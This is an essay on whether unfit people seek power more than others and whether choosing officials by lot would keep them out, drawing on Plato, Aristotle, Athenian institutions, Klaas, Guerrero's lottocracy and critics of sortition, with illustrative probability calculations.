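# Do the wrong people seek power, and would choosing by lot keep them out?

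## The two claims and their ancient sources

Plato and many writers after him claimed that people who want power are unfit to hold it more often than chance would predict. A second claim, with its own authors and evidence, is that a state can solve this problem through sortition, or selection by lot, which means filling offices by random draw from a defined pool of people.

The first claim is that unfit people make up a larger share of power-seekers than of the general population. A power-seeker here is anyone who puts themselves forward for a post that gives control over others, whatever their motive. The claim can be true even if most power-seekers are decent. "Unfit" can mean dishonest or incompetent, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

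The second claim, that the lot is the remedy, requires the first to be true and three other conditions to hold. The draw must reach people who would never have applied, those people must be able to do the work, and other remedies, such as examinations, audits or plain compulsion, must work less well. A person can therefore accept the first claim and reject the second, as Plato did, or favour the lot for reasons unrelated to the character of office-seekers.

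The two claims are connected by self-selection, in which people's own choice to apply or decline decides who is in the pool. Suppose that one adult in ten is unfit for some office, and that 30% of the unfit apply for it but only 10% of everybody else. Out of 1,000 adults, 30 unfit people and 90 others apply, so a quarter of the applicants are unfit. Economists use the term adverse selection when the people least suited to a post are the most likely to apply. A fair draw among the applicants will seat an unfit person a quarter of the time. A draw among all 1,000 adults, with no right to refuse, will do so a tenth of the time. The improvement comes entirely from the wider pool. An election among the same applicants could do better or worse than the draw among them, depending on whether voters spot the unfit candidates or the unfit candidates campaign harder.

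The question now also applies to AI. Companies are building powerful AI systems, and both they and governments need people to decide whether those systems are safe enough to use. There is reason to worry about who applies for these posts, because they bring influence over a technology that affects nearly everyone. Choosing people by lot is also a worry, because the work requires judging specialised evidence. Ancient Greek writers raised both concerns about offices in their own cities.

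### Plato's reluctant rulers

In Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), the first claim arises in an argument about what rulers are for. Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that rulers tend their subjects as shepherds tend sheep, for the shepherd's profit. He adds that a just man loses by taking office, because his own affairs fall into disorder, he takes nothing from the public, and he annoys his friends by refusing to do them unjust favours. The opposite is true of an unjust man in all these respects.

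Socrates replies that every art serves its object, not its practitioner. A doctor, as a doctor, works for the patient's health, and a pilot works for the sailors' safety. Any fee the doctor earns comes from a separate art, that of earning wages. Ruling is also an art, so in itself it benefits only the ruled. Nobody will therefore rule without some kind of wage, which can be money, honour, or a penalty for refusing. Good people will not rule for money, because they do not want to be hirelings (if they take it openly) or thieves (if they take it in secret), nor for honour, because they do not covet it. They rule to avoid the penalty, and the chief penalty, Socrates says at 347c, is "to be governed by someone worse". Fearing this, they take office as a necessary evil when they can find nobody better or equally good to hand it to. Socrates suggests that this may be why people think it disgraceful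 to seek office without waiting for compulsion. In a city of good men, he says at 347d, the citizens would compete to escape office as eagerly as they now compete to hold it.

The theory of the arts is the weakest part of the argument, and Thrasymachus concedes it grudgingly. But he and Socrates agree on a point that doesn't depend on it, which is that office is worth more to a person who means to abuse it. This is a claim about incentives, so it would predict different applicants if the office paid differently or if a dishonest holder could profit from it more or less easily. Plato's argument also allows for good people who seek office unasked because they fear worse rulers, though an observer would have trouble telling them from ambitious people.

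Plato returns to the subject in the seventh book, after the image of the cave, in which philosophers who have seen the truth must go back down and govern. He writes that the city whose future rulers are "least eager to rule" is necessarily the best governed, and the city with the most eager rulers is the worst (520d). People who are starved of any good of their own enter public affairs to grab it there, so office becomes a prize, and the fight over it destroys both them and the city (521a-b). Plato's Socrates therefore says that rulers must not be "lovers of rule", or they will face rivals who love it too. The city needs rulers who have a better life to go back to, and Socrates and his companion Glaucon can think of no life except the philosopher's that leads people to look down on political office.

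None of this supports choosing rulers at random. Reluctance alone does not qualify anyone to rule, since lazy and incompetent people are often reluctant too. Plato wants the city to educate a small group for years, pick out those who best understand the principles of government, and compel them to serve. John Stuart Mill, in a line Shorey quotes in a note, credited Plato with the view that power should go to "the person most unwilling to accept it". That description leaves out the training, which is at least as important to Plato's scheme as reluctance.

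The *Republic* treats the lot as a symptom of democracy. At 557a, Plato says democracy begins when the poor win a civil conflict, kill or exile some of their opponents, and share citizenship and office equally among those who remain, filling offices mostly by lot. Socrates then mocks the freedom of democratic citizens to refuse office even if they are qualified, which is the opposite of his own remedy of compelling the able to rule. He sums up democracy as giving equality "to equals and unequals alike".

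Plato was more accepting of the lot in the *Laws* (R. G. Bury's translation, 1926), his last dialogue, which designs a second city in practical detail. He distinguishes two kinds of equality. One gives everybody the same, and any lawgiver can achieve it by using the lot. The other, which he calls the truest and best, gives more to the better and less to the worse. Plato argues that a city that insisted on the second kind alone would provoke civil strife, so it must also use the lot "on account of the discontent of the masses", though "as seldom as possible", and pray that luck will guide the draw towards justice.

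Plato's procedures leave little to chance. For the council of 360, citizens vote until they have 180 names from each of four property classes. A draw then removes half, and the rest must pass a test before they take their seats. For the market-stewards, citizens elect ten candidates and draw five, who must also pass scrutiny. Plato uses the lot to leave the choice of priests to the god, but even they must then prove sound birth and a family free of murder. In nearly every case the draw comes between two screens, which are steps that reject some candidates on their merits. Modern writers would call the vote followed by a draw a qualified lottery. Its purpose in the *Laws* is to keep the peace between classes, and Plato does not present it as a way of keeping ambitious men out.

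### Aristotle on having to ask

Aristotle, in the *Politics*, thought it improper that a man who wanted a seat on Sparta's council of elders had to canvass for it. The elders held office for life and judged important cases. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, "the worthiest should be appointed, whether he chooses or not." William Ellis, in an older translation of the same passage (1271a), puts the duty more broadly: everyone ought to carry out any office he is fit for, willing or unwilling.

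He argues that the Spartan lawgiver wanted ambitious citizens and relied on their ambition to fill the council, because nobody without ambition would ask for a seat. Yet ambition and avarice, he adds, cause more crimes than almost any other passion. This is one of the clearest ancient descriptions of self-selection. Requiring men to apply selects for those willing to ask, and that willingness may have little to do with their worth.

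The Spartan case is weaker evidence about character than it looks. Aristotle reports that many elders were notorious for taking bribes and showing partiality, but he also complains that they served for life and were not properly held to account. Either fact might explain the bribes without appeal to the men's ambition. In the same chapter he describes the ephors, powerful magistrates whom Sparta chose from the whole people, as quite ordinary men who were often very poor. Some of them had recently taken bribes and done their best to ruin the state, so a broad pool had not kept corruption out. He also says that rich men in Carthage could in effect buy the highest offices, which points to another cause of corruption, since a man who has paid for his office will want his money back.

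Aristotle's remedy for canvassing at Sparta was to compel the worthiest men to hold office, much as in Plato. He comes closest to joining the two claims in the fifth book of the *Politics*, where he says that Heraea, a small city in Arcadia, replaced election with selection by lot because the voters kept choosing men who intrigued for office. He mentions this in passing, as an example of a constitution that changed without a revolution, and does not say whether the officials improved.

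### The pilot

The best-known ancient argument against the lot concerns skill. Xenophon reports it as an accusation in his defence of Socrates, the *Memorabilia* (1.2.9). The accuser said Socrates taught young men to despise the constitution by calling it foolish to appoint officials by lot, when nobody would choose a pilot, a builder or a flute-player that way, and mistakes in those crafts do far less harm than mistakes in government. We therefore have the argument second hand, from a hostile witness. Xenophon does not deny that Socrates used it, and he does not defend the lot against it. He answers only the charge that such talk made the young violent.

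Others were using the same argument at about this time. The *Dissoi Logoi*, an anonymous Greek work that scholars usually date to the end of the fifth century BC, criticises popular orators who wanted offices filled by lot. Equality by Lot's *The Dissoi logoi on sortition* (2014) reprints the passage, which objects that these men do not assign tasks to their own household slaves by lot, when the cook might end up driving the team. About four centuries later, the Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria developed the comparison. In *On the Special Laws, Book IV*, he describes a steersman who has trained from his earliest years, crossed most seas and studied the harbours. Nobody, he argues, would replace this steersman with a man chosen by lot, who could wreck the ship in calm weather.

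The Greeks knew that the comparison works against any method that ignores skill. Plato applies it to oligarchy at 551c of the *Republic*, where he says that a city that picks its rulers by wealth is like a shipowner who refuses the helm to the better pilot for being poor. The objection applies to elections too. In the third book of the *Memorabilia*, Xenophon's Socrates says that a man who works to win votes for the post of general but neglects to learn the job deserves punishment. A little later, a scarred veteran named Nicomachides comes back from the elections complaining that Athens has passed him over for Antisthenes, who he says has never served in the infantry and understands nothing but making money. Socrates doubts that this disqualifies Antisthenes if he can keep the men supplied.

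That exchange anticipates a modern reply from a blog that favours sortition. Equality by Lot (2015) objects that the pilot argument assumes people agree on who the pilots of politics are. Passengers can agree on who knows how to steer, but citizens disagree about whose advice to take on which subject, and settling that is a large part of politics. The reply is strong for a legislature, where the disputes are often about goals. It is much weaker for a post with a definite technical task, where observers can agree on what a mistake looks like even if they cannot agree on whom to appoint. The strength of the pilot objection therefore depends on the job, and Athens filled different jobs in different ways.

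### How Athens used the lot

According to the scholarly article *Greeks Drawing Lots*, the Greeks had been drawing lots for some three centuries before democracy, to share out inheritances, war booty and land in new colonies. The draw was a human decision, not an appeal to an oracle. It expressed the idea that everyone in the group had an equal claim to a share, and the democrats extended this idea to public office.

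The fullest surviving description of the system is the *Athenian Constitution*, written in the later fourth century BC by Aristotle or one of his pupils. Athens filled almost all its routine posts by lot. These included seats on the Council of Five Hundred, which had fifty men from each of ten tribes, prepared the Assembly's business and supervised the other officials. Athens also drew lots for the inspectors of markets, of weights and measures, and of the grain trade, the commissioners of roads, the keepers of the prison and the treasurers of Athena. Most of these men worked in boards, usually of five or ten, so the lot rarely put one unsuitable person in sole charge.

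There were several checks on the draw. Every official, whether chosen by lot or elected, was examined before taking office. The examiners asked the nine archons, the city's senior magistrates, who their parents and grandparents were, where their family tombs and household shrines stood, and whether they treated their parents well, paid their taxes and had served on the required campaigns. Anyone present could then bring an accusation, and the Council and a law court voted. The examination tested a candidate's standing as a citizen and, roughly, his character. None of the recorded questions concerned his ability to do the job.

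Ten times a year, the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their jobs properly, and auditors from the Council checked their accounts. When a magistrate left office, a separate board of ten auditors examined his accounts. If a jury convicted him of embezzlement or taking bribes, he had to pay back ten times the sum. After the audit, any citizen had three more days to bring a charge against him. Terms generally lasted a year, and a man could hold most civil posts only once in his life, though he could serve on the Council twice. The president of the Council's standing committee, who kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries, served for one night and one day and could never serve again.

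The Athenians filled some offices by election rather than by lot. They elected the ten generals and all other military officers, who, unlike civil magistrates, could serve any number of times. They also elected the treasurer of the military fund, the managers of the festival fund, the superintendent of springs and the master-builders of warships. Experience mattered in these posts, and a blunder could lose the city a war, a great deal of money or its water supply. So the Athenians, who used the lot more thoroughly than anyone else in history, had in effect accepted the pilot objection for the jobs most like piloting. The division between the two methods changed over time. The city had once elected the clerk who kept its records, choosing distinguished men, but by the time of the *Athenian Constitution* it chose him by lot.

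The Athenian system also relied on volunteers. Jury service, which the *Athenian Constitution* describes in most detail, was voluntary and open to any citizen over thirty who owed the state nothing and had kept his civil rights. A volunteer dropped a boxwood ticket bearing his name into one of his tribe's chests. A magistrate then drew black and white dice, one for every five tickets, and white meant selection. Each man chosen drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court, and an attendant handed him a staff in that court's colour so that he could not enter another. The stated aim was to stop anyone from packing a court with jurors of his choice. The draw did this well, but it had no effect on who volunteered. Candidates for the magistracies filled by lot also volunteered, and a law reserving the treasurerships of Athena for the richest class had lapsed in practice.

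Pay also affected who took part. When attending the Assembly was unpaid, people stayed away, and politicians tried many devices before settling on a fee, which later rose. Jurors received three obols a day. Corruption could also occur before the draw. The local districts, or demes, once handled the allotment of certain posts and took to selling them, until the city transferred most of those draws to the tribes. The Athenians' use of examinations and tenfold fines suggests that they did not trust the lot alone to produce honest officials.

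Athens did have one public duty that nobody volunteered for. Every man in his sixtieth year had to arbitrate private lawsuits unless he held another office that year or was abroad, and he lost his civil rights if he refused. The city still used the lot here, but only to decide which cases each man heard.

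## The view that lot keeps the unfit out

Athens filled most of its offices by lot from among volunteers. Modern advocates would draw from all adult citizens, so nobody would have to seek office to hold it. If power-seekers are unfit more often than other people, this ought to help, but few of the best-known advocates argue for the lot on that ground. The political scientist Brian Klaas has made one of the fullest recent cases that the wrong people seek power, and he does not want to choose officials by lot. The philosophers John Burnheim and Alexander Guerrero and the political theorist Hélène Landemore want lots to take over much or all of the work of elections, but most of their reasons would hold even if politicians were as decent as anybody else. Anyone who wants to defend the lot as a remedy for bad character therefore has to combine Klaas's account of who seeks power with the institutions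 Guerrero proposes.

### Klaas on who wants power

Klaas, who teaches at University College London, interviewed more than 500 people, including war criminals and cult leaders, for his book *Corruptible* (2021). In a podcast interview, Mindscape's *Brian Klaas on Power and the Temptation of Corruption*, he said he believes that most people are pretty good, and that he wanted to know why the people at the top so often are not. Part of his answer is that people likely to abuse power, whom he calls corruptible, seek it more than others do and are often better at getting it. He also thinks power changes whoever holds it, so he accepts Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, but he thinks the remark leaves out the question of who seeks power in the first place.

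Klaas illustrates self-selection with a homeowners' association in Arizona, whose president he calls Martin McFife. In Big Think's *Why psychopaths rise to power*, he describes how McFife purged his rivals from the association, made rules about gravel and the trimming of palm trees, and fined neighbours who broke them. When residents tried to recall him, he targeted them too. Most people see running such an association as a chore, so the job is left to those who enjoy control for its own sake. The economist Arnold Kling reports in *Can We Pick Better Leaders?* that Klaas advises offering decent pay and other incentives so that people with better motives apply. The story explains how adverse selection could work, but Klaas picked it because it was egregious, so it doesn't show how common such presidents are.

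Klaas does not think the pattern is the same everywhere. The New Statesman (2022) retells his account of Stebbins, a remote village in Alaska where every police officer had a conviction for domestic violence. So few people applied that the force had to take whoever did. The police in Doraville, Georgia, showed off an armoured personnel carrier in their recruitment videos. New Zealand's police built their campaign around helping the community and, according to the Santa Barbara Independent, attracted more women and ethnic-minority applicants. "Rotten systems attract rotten people," Klaas told Mindscape. He cited an experiment in which the students who wanted civil-service careers were those who cheated at dice in India, but the honest ones in Denmark. If he is right, the same office could attract bad applicants in one country and good ones in another, and a lottery would be more useful in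 the first.

Most of Klaas's remedies follow from this. He wants organisations to seek out people who are not looking for power, to design each hiring process as though the worst person in the world had applied, and to watch the people at the top most closely. Kling reports that Klaas considers the lot impractical for choosing officials and would use it only to fill an advisory assembly, whose advice elected politicians could ignore if they explained in public why they disagreed. Kling partly likes the idea, but he worries that ordinary people have dangerous biases too, such as childish views about economics.

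Unlike Klaas, Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist at the Wharton School, proposed choosing leaders at random, in a New York Times essay that also ran as Star Tribune's *Sometimes the worst people run for office* (2023). He worries about the "dark triad", psychologists' name for Machiavellianism (manipulative scheming), narcissism and psychopathy. In a passage that Equality by Lot's *Adam Grant endorses randomly selected officials* (2023) quotes, he argues that people with these traits would reach the top less often if nobody voted. He concedes that a lottery could deprive a country of its next Lincoln, but thinks it more important to limit exposure to bad characters. His argument for the lot rests only on character. The blog wants more sortition but called his version "risible", because he would choose individual officials by lot and not a body of people.

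### What the lottocrats argue

In his 2014 article "Against Elections", whose opening Equality by Lot reprinted, Guerrero argues that a system of lotteries is a legitimate alternative to electoral democracy, and a better one than elections. Most people assume that the only legitimate alternative is direct democracy, which they expect to produce bad policy. Guerrero called his system lottocracy and wrote a book about it, *Lottocracy: Democracy Without Elections* (2024). It has no elections at all because he thinks that any system in which they remain a significant part will keep many of their faults, as he explained in Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero’s new book* (2024).

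Guerrero's central argument, which he restates as a dilemma in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), is that voters know too little to hold officials to account. Elections make officials serve the public only if voters can monitor them. To do that, voters need to know what their representative has done, understand the issue, and judge whether the decision was good for the country or for themselves. Most voters know little of this, and it isn't reasonable for them to spend the time finding out, since a single vote almost never decides anything. If representatives follow the opinions of uninformed voters, they will make bad policy. If they don't, voters can't tell when to punish them, and powerful interests gain influence over them. Guerrero calls the result capture, meaning that officials use their posts to advance the interests of the powerful where those conflict with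 good or responsive policy.

Decent people have no special protection against capture. Guerrero writes that some captured officials know exactly whom they are harming, but he finds it perhaps more worrying that others sincerely come to believe whatever suits their backers. The sincere ones hear from a narrow set of experts, attend to the problems their backers care about, and rationalise, as everybody does. Guerrero's argument implies that capture would return if a country replaced every politician with someone of average character but kept holding elections.

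Campaign money also influences who reaches office. Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* excerpts an essay in which Guerrero says powerful interests ensure that the only viable candidates are people congenial to them. On this account, donors and industries select candidates for agreeing with them. A lottery removes their opportunity to do so, because members chosen by lot never run for office and have no re-election to pay for.

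He makes other complaints about elections in UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast Alex Guerrero* (2023). Officials neglect problems such as climate change because they get no credit for benefits that arrive after the next election. Two-party competition turns politics into a fight between hostile camps. And legislatures do not resemble the people they govern. White Americans make up 74% of Congress and 58% of the population, according to a review of the book in Boston Review, and the median member's net worth is more than twelve times that of the median household. A lottery would correct these imbalances if the people it picked agreed to serve, whether or not the legislators they replaced were honest.

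Guerrero comes closest to the character argument in his replies to readers of Equality by Lot, where he says his main objection to rule by elites is that their aims depart from the proper purposes of politics. He separates this from the objection that they know too little. But he attributes the bad aims to an elite's interests and preferences, and does not mention a personality type that craves control. He also guesses that not that many people both benefit massively from the present system and care only about themselves. His case for lottocracy therefore does not rely on the claim that power-seekers are unfit.

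Other supporters of the lot disagree with his diagnosis, but they don't blame politicians' character either. Yoram Gat, who writes for the blog, objected under the excerpts that voters disapprove of politicians and re-elect them anyway, whereas if ignorance were the main fault of elections, politicians would fool voters into liking them. He thinks the problem is that in a large population only members of a small elite are well known enough to win, which leaves voters with no good alternatives. Terry Bouricius, who served in Vermont's legislature, recalled in the same discussion that most of his colleagues had no "evil intent" and had wanted the honour of the office and public recognition of their success. He added that most of his own speeches in the chamber had been electoral theatre with no hope of persuading anyone. Zakaras (2010), following Mill, argues in *Lot and Democratic Representation*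 that even well-intentioned elites overlook the worries of the poor because their own are different.

Burnheim, who wrote *Is Democracy Possible?* (1985), objects to giving one body power over everything. A comment under the same post, evidently his since the next reader addresses him by name, summarises the argument. Members of a general legislature trade their votes on matters they don't care about for votes on matters they do. A small, well-organised group can use this trading to win over a party and then a majority, so decisions depend on the trading and hardly at all on their merits. Burnheim would hand each area of policy to a separate body, statistically representative of the people most affected by it. He warns that sortition won't cure the problem while a single body still decides everything. Vote-trading doesn't require bad motives, since a legislator who cared only about hospitals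 would have good reason to do it.

Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes government by large "mini-publics" of randomly chosen citizens. newDemocracy's *Politics Without Politicians* (2020) describes her system as lottocratic rule combined with crowdsourcing, in which anyone can contribute. In a remark quoted in *Democracy*, an online compilation, she told the journalist Ezra Klein that people are starting to see the limits of choosing rulers when they could be choosing outcomes. Her complaint is that elections let citizens decide too little, whoever wins. According to Boston Review, Guerrero objects to her view that self-selection skews political participation along every demographic line that matters. Here again he is concerned about which groups are missing, and does not claim that the people who take part are worse.

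### Guerrero's single-issue legislatures

Guerrero has worked out his institutions in more detail than the others, and they would suit a reader of Klaas equally well. In the 2021 paper he proposed replacing the US Congress with thirty legislatures of 300 members each. His book *Lottocracy* has twenty legislatures of 450, according to a review by the philosopher Amanda Greene (2026). Both versions seat 9,000 people, and each legislature covers one area of policy, such as agriculture, health care or immigration. Members serve for three years, and a third of them leave each year, so newcomers always sit alongside people with some experience. Every adult citizen is in the draw. Greene reports that Guerrero puts a person's lifetime chance of serving in some lottocratic body at roughly 12%. That figure must include the state and local bodies he also proposes, since the federal ones would take only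 3,000 new members a year.

Each legislature handles a single issue so that its members, who are amateurs at legislation, can learn the job. Guerrero thinks they have time to understand water policy or schools, but not everything that Congress handles. At the start of each session, advocacy groups and citizens' groups put forward proposals, and members in their second or third year choose which to take up. The whole body then hears from experts, activists and people with a stake in the matter. Next, members consult the public, online or at town-hall meetings in their home areas. They deliberate, draft a bill, publish it for comment and vote. The bill becomes law directly or, in some versions, with the agreement of the executive or of another single-issue legislature.

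Much depends on who counts as an expert. Guerrero would recognise experts by their advanced degrees, professional experience or peer-reviewed research, though he also counts the knowledge people gain from their jobs and lives. All experts would have to disclose who funds and employs them. A profession could certify a pool of experts and the legislature could draw speakers from it at random, so that an industry hoping to control the evidence would have to buy off a whole academic field. Advocates would qualify to speak by collecting signatures or endorsements. An assembly of veteran members would oversee the process.

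The reviewer for Boston Review doubts this would hold. Both the experts and the agenda might be captured. Few people would know that a legislature on water quality existed, or have the time and money to prepare a proposal for it, but an industry facing stricter rules would. The industry could flood the legislature with proposals that distract members from those rules. Choosing members by lot can't prevent this, because the influence comes after they are chosen.

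Guerrero protects members partly by paying them well. The 2021 paper suggests about $500,000 a year, or a significant multiple of a person's usual income. According to the review, the book suggests a floor of perhaps $100,000, and 1.1 times normal income for anyone who already earns more. Members would also get relocation expenses, help in fitting service around family and work, and legal protection against penalties from their employers. In return they would have to avoid prohibited contact with interested parties while serving, refuse money and favours from them before and after, and submit to monitoring. Guerrero points out that courts manage something similar with juries in high-profile cases. He does not make service compulsory, because the state can force people to attend but can't easily force them to do their best. This allows some self-selection, since people can decline.

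The reviewer replies that a country could impose the same bans and monitoring on elected politicians. That objection is fair, and it narrows what the lot itself contributes to removing the need to win votes and the debts and habits that come with it. Greene thinks this may matter to Guerrero for moral as well as practical reasons. Nobody who holds power under his system owes it to anyone, so members are free to do what seems best. He compares them to the few unhurt survivors of a plane crash, who become responsible for everyone else without having asked to be.

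### How much a lottery could gain

An example shows how much this would help against bad character. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real office. Suppose, as before, that 10% of adults are unfit, but that 20% of the unfit now apply, compared with 2% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 adults, 20 unfit people and 18 fit ones would apply, so about 53% of applicants would be unfit, compared with 10% of people chosen in a compulsory draw from all adults.

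However, few offices go to applicants at random. Suppose that a screen, such as an examination or a background check, passes 90% of the fit and 20% of the unfit. About 16 fit applicants and 4 unfit ones get through, so about 20% of those who pass are unfit. The screen undoes most of the harm of self-selection, but the share of unfit people is still twice what the draw would produce.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of unfit people for each fit one. Let *u* be the unfit share of the population. Let *a* stand for the rate at which a group applies and *p* for the rate at which its applicants pass the screen. In a population of *N* people, the number of unfit who get through is *N* × *u* × *a*(unfit) × *p*(unfit), and the number of fit who get through is *N* × (1 − *u*) × *a*(fit) × *p*(fit). Dividing one by the other removes *N* and leaves:

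odds after screening = *u*/(1 − *u*) × *a*(unfit)/*a*(fit) × *p*(unfit)/*p*(fit)

In the example, the odds are 1/9 × 10 × 2/9, or about 0.25, meaning one unfit person for every four fit ones. A compulsory draw from everybody sets both ratios to 1 and leaves the odds at 1/9. Screening applicants is therefore better than the draw only when the two ratios multiply to less than 1. Since the unfit here are ten times as likely to apply, the screen must pass them at less than a tenth of the rate for the fit. A screen that passes 90% of the fit, for instance, must pass fewer than 9% of the unfit to beat the draw.

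The table shows the same screen with weaker and stronger links between seeking office and being unfit for it. In every row, a draw from the whole population would seat an unfit person 10% of the time.

| How many times likelier the unfit are to apply | Unfit among applicants | Unfit after the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 7% |
| 4.5 | 33% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 20% |
| 20 | 69% | 33% |

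With this fairly ordinary screen, choosing by lot does better only if the unfit are more than four and a half times as likely as the fit to apply. The lottery's defenders therefore need to show either that the unfit are much more likely to seek power or that the screens in use are weak.

Klaas gives them a reason to think that some are. He suggests that dark-triad traits may make people both crave power and be better at getting it. An election would then be a screen that favours the wrong people. If unfit candidates were twice as likely as fit ones to win, the odds in the example would rise to 20/9, and 69% of the winners would be unfit. The case for the lot is strongest here, because the draw removes both ratios. It is much weaker for a post whose applicants already face a strict examination and a thorough background check.

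The number of seats matters too. A fair draw of 450 members from a population that is 10% unfit will include about 45 unfit people, and between 32 and 58 in roughly nineteen draws out of twenty. They will almost never form a majority. A draw for a single post has a one-in-ten chance of putting an unfit person in charge, with no colleagues to outvote them. The blog's complaint is therefore stronger against Grant's proposal, which runs that risk, than against Guerrero's legislatures. A draw also seats outstanding people only in proportion to their share of the population.

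All of this assumes that most adults could do the job. That is plausible if "unfit" means dishonest, but it may be badly wrong if it means incompetent. Suppose that 90% of adults could not do the work even with training, and that most of them know it, so only 2% of the incompetent apply, compared with 20% of the competent. A draw from everybody then picks an incompetent person 90% of the time. Self-selection lowers that to 47% for a draw from the applicants, and the same screen lowers it further to 17%.

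Guerrero answers that members would have time, pay and expert help to learn a single subject. The Boston Review critic accepts that anyone could, with enough training, learn to judge how policies affect people's lives and to weigh everyone's interests, but asks how long it would take. The critic notes that more than half of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, and that a member has three years to learn to evaluate expert testimony on a hugely complicated subject, after which the body loses whatever that member has learned. Guerrero sees the problem most clearly in the oversight of government agencies, whose heads his legislatures could appoint. He told UVA Law that experienced administrators might explain away their failures, and that ordinary citizens might be unable to tell whether the explanations were sound. He thinks elected politicians have much the same difficulty and are also captured,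 so choosing by lot need not do worse, but he calls it an open question whether anyone can design a system that handles the problem.

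## The view that competition and accountability do better

Defenders of elections can accept most of what Klaas says about the people who seek power. They argue that voters can choose the better of the ambitious people who compete for office, then keep them in line by threatening to remove them. An early version of this argument appears in *Federalist No. 57*, a 1788 newspaper essay by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison supporting the proposed US Constitution. Opponents had charged that the House of Representatives would fill with men with little sympathy for ordinary people. The essay answers that every constitution should first obtain rulers with the most wisdom to see the common good and the most virtue to pursue it, and then take the best precautions for "keeping them virtuous" in office.

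The author gives five reasons to expect loyalty from representatives. Voters will usually choose people with some merit, and the winners will feel grateful to them, at least for a time. Pride and vanity will attach the winners to a system that honours them. Frequent elections will remind them that they must return to private life unless they have served well. They and their friends will also have to live under the laws they pass. The author thinks merit, gratitude and pride would not be nearly enough without frequent elections. Only the last of the five reasons would clearly apply to a legislature drawn by lot, though it might be stronger there because members would return to private life sooner.

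### Picking better people and giving them a reason to behave

Voters select when they choose among candidates, and again when they decide whether to keep an incumbent whose work they have seen. An invented example shows how much the decision to keep or dismiss can matter. Suppose that a quarter of the candidates for 100 seats are unfit, compared with a tenth of all adults, and that voters at first can't tell the difference, so 25 of the winners are unfit. At every later election they dismiss half of the unfit members and, by mistake, a tenth of the fit ones. They fill the empty seats from the same pool of candidates. If *x* is the unfit share before an election, the share afterwards is:

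0.5*x* + 0.25 × (0.5*x* + 0.1 × (1 − *x*))

The first term represents the unfit members who keep their seats, and the rest represents the unfit newcomers. Over four elections, the share of unfit members falls from 25% to 17.5%, 13%, about 10%, and then about 9%. Drawing new members by lot from all adults gives 10% on average every time, because drawn members leave at the end of their terms however well they served.

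All this depends on voters being able to tell good members from bad. If they dismissed both at the same rate, the unfit share would stay at 25%. Guerrero's argument that voters can't monitor officials would therefore, if correct, undermine this case for elections. But Swedish data on politicians' ability suggest that elections can select quite well, at least in Sweden.

An election also changes how officials behave. Suppose that a company offers an official a reward worth *B* for a bad decision. She will refuse if:

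*c* + *qF* + *dV* > *B*

Here *c* is the money needed to overcome her conscience, *q* is the chance that someone catches her, and *F* is the penalty if they do. *V* is the value she places on another term, and *d* is the amount by which taking the reward would lower her chance of winning one. If *V* is $500,000 and *d* is 20 percentage points, the next election adds $100,000 to the reward needed to buy her. *dV* is zero for a member drawn by lot who can't serve again, and for an elected official who is about to retire. Supporters of the lot can answer that a draw from everybody raises the average *c*, if power-seekers have weaker consciences. They can add that a government chosen by lot can also raise *q* and *F*, as Athens did with its audits and tenfold fines.

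### Ambition as a safeguard and a signal

The threat of losing an election deters only people who want to stay in office. Plato's reluctant rulers would be glad to leave, so his city has to rely on their training. Elections best restrain people who badly want power. The *Federalist* essay accordingly counts "ambition itself" among the ties that bind representatives to the public.

Wanting a post can also be a sign of commitment. Somebody who hopes to join a water board has a reason to spend years learning about water, unlike somebody with a tiny chance of being picked by lottery. Applying takes time and risks rejection, which puts off people who care little about the work. Candidates' willingness to apply anyway gives voters, or whoever makes the appointment, some information about them that would not be used in a lottery.

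Applying for a post is a useful signal of commitment only if it is easier or more worthwhile for committed people than for everyone else. Campaigns for high office are a poor test because they are also easy for the rich and attractive to people who enjoy control. A candidate can also campaign hard without preparing for the job, as Xenophon's Socrates complained about would-be generals. An examination in the subject is a better test because the effort it takes is useful in the post. The argument is therefore stronger for technical appointments than for seats in a legislature.

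Guerrero answers that members can learn a single subject after the draw. According to a summary by Equality by Lot, he thinks they would have more time for this than politicians, who must also travel, claim credit and raise money. That is plausible for a three-year term, but less so for an oversight jury, a short-lived panel of citizens drawn by lot to decide one narrow question about an official's or company's conduct. Jurors might have only days or weeks to learn, so the argument for choosing people who have already prepared is harder to answer for these juries than for Guerrero's legislatures.

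### Accountability or deference

Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick (2021), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, make one of the most careful modern cases against the lot by comparing the incentives people would face under election and under lot. The case doesn't require elected politicians to be wiser or better than anyone else. It assumes that citizens respond to incentives, are not naturally devoted to the public good, and don't know everything. It also assumes that officials strongly want to remain in office, that at least some of them will use it for private gain, that wealth is unequal, and that both systems are well designed.

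Landa and Pevnick do not assume any difference in character between people who run for office and people who don't, so if power-seekers were much worse, the comparison would be more favourable to the lot. They also defend a better electoral system than most countries have. They admit that the comparison is mainly theoretical, since no lottocratic regime exists to study and evidence from existing democracies can't settle the question.

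Landa and Pevnick argue that voters in an election can judge what their representatives have done and replace them, while under a pure lottery the citizens who aren't selected are expected to defer to those who are. They quote Burnheim, who proposes as a convention that people accept the decision of a group that is well informed, well motivated and statistically representative of them. Citizens could still criticise the group or protest, but they would have no formal way to punish it.

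Elections limit how badly representatives can behave before voters remove them, but they also encourage officials to pander to voters who know little. A lottery removes both the reason to pander and the limit on bad behavior. Landa and Pevnick accept that citizens need to defer less to a body chosen by lot when courts or elected bodies can check it. The objection therefore applies much less to an oversight jury whose verdict a court can review than to a sovereign legislature.

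### Whether a draw makes people more equal

Supporters of the lot say it gives everyone the same chance of power. Landa and Pevnick reply that the system around a perfectly fair draw could still be unequal. They agree with Guerrero that elections fall short, because groups with money can shape what poorly informed voters believe. Officials also have a lot of freedom between elections, and a single vote every few years is a crude way to judge their decisions on dozens of issues.

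Both problems would remain if members were chosen by lot. The members would bring the public's opinions with them, so energy companies would still try to influence what the public thinks about climate change. Guerrero answers that advertising can make a candidate likeable but gives a randomly chosen person little guidance on how to write a law. Landa and Pevnick expect rich groups to adapt by promoting broad ideologies, recruiting citizens to them, and rewarding the members who champion them.

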